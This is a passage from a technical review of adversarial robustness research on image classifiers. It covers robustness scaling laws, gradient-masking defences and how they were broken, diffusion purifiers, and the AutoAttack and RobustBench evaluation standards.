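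In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images by training the same transformer for the same number of epochs and varying only the proportion of these images in the training data. They drew the generated images from a pool of 50 million and measured robust accuracy against 40-step PGD.

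| Share of generated images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so much of the apparent trade-off between them on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of images. On the leaderboard, Wang and colleagues' robust WRN-28-10 has 92.44% clean accuracy, only 2.3 points below the 94.78% of an ordinary WRN-28-10. But when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models had 7.6 points less clean accuracy on average.

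In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores may be inflated because huge generated datasets contain near-duplicates of test images. The test images with the closest matches benefited most, and training on the most similar 1% of generated images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. But selecting that 1% requires the test images, which ordinary training does not use. A generator that has seen only training images should produce equally close matches for any new image of the same kind. The scores therefore seem fair for CIFAR-10, but they could overstate robustness on images from other sources.

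### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

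They adapted a formula from research on language models. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID, the fitted TRADES loss on the test images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and reduce the benefit of each additional image. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

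$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

These constants give the following predictions:

| Case | Parameters | Images | FID | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 record model | 366 million | 500 million | 1.76 | 0.70 | 73% |
| No limit on size, 2024 image quality | unlimited | unlimited | 1.76 | 0.56 | 83% |
| $10^{30}$ operations, perfect images | about 3 trillion | about 45 trillion | 0 | 0.49 | 89% |
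| No limit on size, perfect images | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the dataset. One training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with 3 in ordinary training, mainly because of the ten PGD steps. With good images, it is most efficient to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and reached 71.59% robust accuracy instead of 70.69%.

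The record model trained on 300 million different generated images, 100 million from each of three generators. Training drew 500 million samples from these, so the network saw many images twice. It also saw one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another model, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

### How far the fit extends

The formula predicted losses well on two generated datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. The record model, which used about six times as much computation as the largest run behind the fit, also came close to its predicted accuracy, so the formula seems reliable over this range. It implies that using ten times the record model's computation, split evenly between a larger network and more images of the same quality, would raise accuracy by about 2.4 points.

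The predicted ceiling is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues think people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, and estimate that matching them would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which they put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is about 700 million times the computation behind the record model, and no experiment comes near it.

The formula also assumes that a floor exists. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other curves, including a plain power law with no floor. For $10^{25}$ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three fits predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The researchers describe these results as similar, but the same straight line converts them to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The line cannot hold at very low losses, since it gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. Even the other fit with a floor gives a maximum accuracy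 of 87% instead of 90%.

All the runs used WideResNets and one training recipe, so a better method could have different constants. The estimate of $10^{30}$ suggests that this recipe will not reach human performance through scale alone, though the exact exponent means little.

### The highest scores by late 2026

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since 2024. The highest published robust accuracy appears to be 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, from a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs. With 2,000 epochs of training, their smaller transformer scored 71.31%, only 0.6 points above WRN-70-16, and their larger one scored 72.17%. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs added another 2.8 points.

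This result is not in RobustBench's table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on the leaderboard. Bunzel gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, a variant of that model, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. The lower figure is the one to use because every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy has risen more steeply on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 from 2020 at 34.96% and a transformer from 2023 at 59.56%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% for a one-billion-parameter transformer trained with more than a billion captioned web images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% under AutoAttack, presumably at the same budget.

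The 2024 method, AdvXL, made training on that scale practical by using small images and weak attacks for most of it. For the largest model, the images were 84 by 84 pixels and each attack took two steps. A short final stage used full-sized images and three-step attacks. Using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Because web images have captions instead of class labels, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

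In smaller AdvXL runs, increasing network size helped more with a larger dataset and longer training. On the standard ImageNet training set, moving from a large transformer to a "huge" one raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 0.2 points, from 54.7% to 54.9%. On a dataset about ten times larger, with longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. For the large transformer, replacing the standard set with the larger one added 1.4 points, even with the same number of samples processed during training.

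AdvXL's largest model also resisted types of attack it had not trained on. It trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but its robust accuracy was 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained models scored 56.2% and 33.8%.

### Large pretrained vision models

Scale without adversarial training does not produce this robustness. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model trained to match web images with captions, classifies 59.72% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly but none under ten-step PGD at 4/255. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for ordinary CLIP at the same budget on eight other datasets.

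*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of 36 large vision models, found that attacks succeeded less often on models with more training data or parameters. Ten times more data lowered the success rate by 3.2%, and ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4%. These were black-box attacks, so the result doesn't contradict CLIP's complete failure against a white-box attacker.

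Adversarial fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining adds some robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) continued CLIP's training on attacked web images and their captions. Average accuracy across its test datasets was 55.84% on clean images and 38.39% under attack, but the attack budget was only 1/255. Using attacks during pretraining seems to work better. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The version with an ordinary CLIP image encoder was the least robust, and the version with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder was more robust. The most robust version used attacks both in web-scale pretraining of the encoder and when learning to follow instructions about images.

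## Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so researchers have proposed many alternatives. Most of these looked strong only because they made gradients useless to the attacks in their evaluations. This problem is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but following the gradient no longer finds them. Gradient masking had already stalled Biggio and colleagues' search on neural networks in 2013.

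Suppose a defence rounds a single pixel's value $x$ to the nearest tenth, and the classifier is right when the score $10(\text{rounded } x - 0.55)$ is positive. A value of 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.5. A tiny change to $x$ does not alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still cause an error by lowering $x$ to 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and scores −0.5.

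### Recovering a usable gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three forms of gradient masking that result from a defence's design. They called these "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish them from masking that a network learns in training.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get the model's output, but substitutes a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step when computing the gradient backwards. If the step $g$ returns an image close to its input, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

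$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the one-pixel example, this gives a slope of 10 instead of zero, and a single step against it finds the mistake. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attacks became much weaker or failed completely. Even when BPDA works, its gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

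Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the image or the network each time they run. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are random draws of the transformation. If one entry of the gradient is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, a single draw has the right sign about 58% of the time, and the average of 100 draws does about 98% of the time.

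Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long loop of computations. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. An attacker can get around this with a change of variables, writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ using the gradient of the classifier's output $f(h(z))$, which doesn't pass through the loop.

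### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with unproven claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy under the new attacks |
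|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a string of bits | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | 0% |
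| PixelDefend | moves the image towards one that a generative model finds likely | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | trains on attacked images | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | adds attacked images from an earlier model | 15% |

The defences can't be ranked by these figures, because the datasets and perturbation budgets differed. Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, where robustness is easier to achieve. Input transformations and random resizing were tested on ImageNet, and the others on CIFAR-10, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Cascade training was tested with only about half that budget, and PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at that smaller budget. The 47% for PGD training is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

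Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns an input value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for the encoded inputs and measured 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, so the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. This was probably because masking weakened the attack used in training, and the network learned to resist only that weak attack. The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was weak, since examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

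Random resizing has about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers' strongest attack used only a few of them and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed averaging over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT avoids trying every combination by sampling new ones at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

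The change of variables was less successful in practice. Athalye and colleagues used it to find digits that Defense-GAN's generator could produce and that the classifier got wrong. A perfect search for the closest digit would have left those digits unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and altered them enough to stop the attack. The researchers then attacked Defense-GAN with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, which had a reported accuracy of 46%.

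### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

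If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found, because a white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack. The same is true if an attack with an unlimited budget fails on any image, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which had passed all five checks. This defence adds random noise inside a network, with a strength the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes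 with a budget of 4/255, using ten-step PGD with five restarts. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type tested.

The five checks probably missed this because a noisy gradient still points in roughly the right direction. The attack still succeeds more often with more steps or a larger perturbation budget, so it seems to work properly even though it is much weaker than it could be. Comparison with black-box attacks is also less informative for a randomised defence, because randomness disrupts those attacks too. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

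### Designing the attack for the defence

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues centre their advice on adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. Once a defence is finished, the people who built it should try as hard as they can to break it.

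Much of their checklist tests whether the attack itself works. Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful, and the model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing as the perturbation budget grows. If the defence is random, the attack should succeed once the randomness is fixed. If the defence has a non-differentiable component, the attack should work on an otherwise undefended model with the same component. For transfer attacks, the substitute model should be as similar to the defended model as possible.

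Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, but on different halves. Reporting either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, although the model is not robust on any image. The correct figure counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for public code and trained models. For the ICLR study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. But Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, do not.

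By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether these evaluations were reliable. They circumvented all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended baseline model. They had not selected for defences that looked weak, and they published every evaluation they had planned.

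Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler, usually ordinary gradient descent on a better objective. Several of the original evaluations had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even an image that maximised it could have been classified correctly. Against defences that detect adversarial examples, a useful approach was to perturb the input so that its activations at an inner layer of the network resembled those of a real image from another class.

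One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k=1$, outputs of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 become 3.0, 0 and 0. If the second output rises by 0.2, the result jumps to 0, 3.1 and 0. These jumps make the local gradient unreliable for predicting what happens a short distance away. When a loss is this hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying black-box attacks, which compare outputs and do not need the derivative.

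Tramèr et al. (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. AI agents have weakened that conclusion. In a 2025 benchmark led by Nicholas Carlini and cited in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defence code, while a stronger language model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real code. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

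### Diffusion models as purifiers

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the cycle of proposed and broken defences back to ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017. Its most prominent recent example is diffusion purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it before an ordinary classifier sees the result:

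$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and a smaller α means more noise. The noise should be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to keep the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data.

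DiffPure combines randomness with a long denoising loop, and computing its gradient directly requires memory for every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. This method is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, differentiating directly through a shorter denoising process. With this gradient and EOT, PGD reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, while AutoAttack, the standard test, reduced it only to 63.60%.

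BPDA was even less effective, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that this is because BPDA replaces the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients. That approximation works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image almost unchanged, but diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images.

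Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the attack code. In some implementations, rounding made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps, and most attacks averaged over too few draws. They also criticised the usual practice of purifying the final adversarial image only once, since an attacker can often resubmit an image that fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had made the same point about resubmission.

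The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is a purifier that also uses the input image to guide the denoising. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance.

| Purifier | Claimed | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% | 30.86% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | 10.55% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | not tested | 2.73% |

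In the last column, an image counts as robust only if every purification leads to a correct answer, with 20 purifications per image for the first two defences and 128 for MimicDiffusion. This criterion is demanding, because if each purification had an independent 10% chance of failure, only 12% of images would pass all 20. A majority vote over several purifications is a fairer test of how well a purifier could work. With a larger classifier, DiffPure scored 39.45% by majority vote over ten purifications and 17.19% when all ten had to succeed. An adversarially trained network of the same design, published by Wang, Pang and colleagues in 2023, reached 70.69%.

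MimicDiffusion appeared robust mostly because of a software artefact. Its guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it a second time, which standard software does not do by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. With correct gradients, MimicDiffusion scored 25.78% even by majority vote.

Some of the remaining robustness may also come from gradient masking. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers with few diffusion steps are more vulnerable partly because their gradients are easier to compute. Randomness also seems to contribute to the measured robustness. When Nie and colleagues removed it from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

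Kassis and colleagues then reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3%, using smooth changes limited by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm. The same attack left an adversarially trained network with 0.78% accuracy, so the result does not show that purifiers are unusually weak. *TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that resists this attack much better than standard purifiers, whose accuracy the attack reduced to 0.0%.

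### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to need neither adversarial training nor a slow purifier. "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and takes predictions from several of its layers. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as researchers had previously seen with robust models.

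The defence combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. For each layer, the rule subtracts the highest class score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gave that class and returns the third-highest result. This limits the influence of any one layer, but it makes the loss hard to increase by following its gradient.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested models that they trained with the published code. They began by giving the original attack an easier problem, a modified network in which every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of them, so it was too weak to support the original claim. They then improved it in stages:

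| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. Each test used only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain drops this large. The models started about ten points below the claimed 72% because the larger models behind that figure, some of which also used adversarial training, were not public.

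Attacks can contain errors too. In an earlier version of the evaluation, each stage of the attack measured its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

### Masking inside adversarial training

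Adversarial training can produce masking as well. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, the version of adversarial training that penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions. Two runs with identical settings except for the random seed gave very different results:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
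|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who chose between these networks by PGD score would pick the one that is about half as robust as the other. The black-box Square Attack reveals the problem, which is the second of the five warning signs.

Li and colleagues counted a TRADES run as masked if its PGD accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With a robustness weight β of 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were masked. Every run was masked when β was 1, and none was when β was 6 with the same batch size. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common. A PGD score for a TRADES network therefore needs checking against a different kind of attack, although TRADES itself is not a broken defence.

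The masked networks sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, much as in label leaking. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had adapted to the perturbations used in training. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

They also used a measure of whether an attack has finished its search. If $x_k$ is the attack's current image and $g$ is the gradient there, the measure is

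$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ (x+\delta-x_k)\cdot g$$

One measure of gradient masking is how much further the loss could rise within the norm ball if the loss were linear. It is zero when the linear approximation predicts that no allowed perturbation would raise the loss further, and it rose sharply when masking began. Li and colleagues propose monitoring this measure during training and adding Gaussian noise to the images whenever it passes a threshold.

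### A 2026 claim under the same test

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which would exceed the best published result for adversarial training. Their network consists of artificial oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours into alignment over several steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify. The oscillators start in random positions each time the network runs.

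The main evaluation uses AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, Square Attack, transfer attacks and a range of attack strengths. These tests are more thorough than most of the 2018 evaluations, but several are weak for this kind of network. AutoAttack greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness. PGD averaged over only five draws, whereas Zhang and colleagues used up to 100. Randomness can make Square Attack fail, and the transferred examples came from a ResNet-50, which is not a close substitute for a network of oscillators.

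The design also gives some reason for suspicion, because each image passes through repeated updates from a random start, which can produce both stochastic and vanishing gradients. Robust accuracy drops sharply when the oscillators rotate in four dimensions instead of two, even though clean accuracy improves. That could mean the two-dimensional network really is more stable, as Habibi and colleagues believe, or that its gradients are harder to follow. Transferring attacks from the four-dimensional network to the two-dimensional one would help distinguish these explanations, as would running PGD with more steps and gradients averaged over hundreds of random draws. For now, 76.63% is best read as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

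## Standard attack suites and what they miss

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, so most evaluations rely on a standard attack. For years this was PGD, with settings chosen by the defence's developers. PGD can fail even on a network not designed to hide its gradient. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed such failures to PGD's usual fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack to fix both.

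### Two faults in PGD

A large fixed step can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss, and a small one may never reach it. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on several robust networks, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and those runs did not end up any better. Running many steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

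The second fault affects very confident networks. With two classes, the first of them correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_1)\,(\nabla_x z_2 - \nabla_x z_1)$$

Suppose the logits are 300 and 100, and raising one pixel value narrows the gap between them at a rate of 10,000 per unit. A change of 0.02, well within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), closes the gap. But $1-p_1$ is $1/(1+e^{200})$, or about $10^{-87}$. Networks usually run in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD never moves.

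Dividing both logits by 100 gives 3 and 1 and does not change the network's prediction for any image. The gap is now 2 and narrows at a rate of 100 per unit, so the same change of 0.02 closes it. But $1-p_1$ is now $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12, so the gradient is no longer zero and PGD can follow it to a misclassified image.

In a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. Robust accuracy measured with PGD was then much lower.

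### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Auto-PGD, the basis of two of the four attacks, adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole norm ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
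- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step, the attack returns to the best point found so far. The early checkpoints are widely spaced, which leaves time to explore the ball before the search narrows. Each move also combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In the two-pixel example, halving would stop the endless alternation, but a search from the original image would still settle near (1/3, 1/3), because symmetry keeps it on the diagonal.

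To replace the cross-entropy, Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. With a third class with a logit of 0 added to the two-class example, the logits 300, 100 and 0 give the same DLR loss as 3, 1 and 0, which is −0.67. The DLR loss is positive when the prediction is wrong. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses the same numerator without the division, so it depends on the scale of the logits. On individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

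Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, lowered it to 48.53% with DLR.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted version of DLR, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

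The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it, but it also biases each step towards the original image. It uses gradients of the logits, so it still works when the softmax is overconfident.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it moves the model's scores towards a misclassification, and repeats this for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

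### Re-testing more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops of 30 points.

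The table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
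| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected the second and fourth networks, so a better step size alone would not have fixed those evaluations. Against k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did best. Targeted DLR was the most reliable component, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

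Square Attack also gave the lowest or joint lowest robust accuracy on all nine MNIST models. This suggests some gradient masking even in adversarially trained MNIST networks, according to Athalye and colleagues' second warning sign. The likely cause is thresholding like that which Mądry and colleagues found in their own MNIST networks, which leaves many pixels with zero gradient.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests, including one where it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

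Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later results support treating it as no more than that. The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" appeared robust under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell sharply under attacks designed for it.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench made this test a public protocol. Each leaderboard fixes a dataset, a norm and a budget, and marks the entries that used extra training data. RobustBench also publishes many of the trained networks so that other researchers can attack them.

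The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- networks whose gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere;
- networks that can give different outputs for the same image;
- networks that run an optimisation loop to make each prediction.

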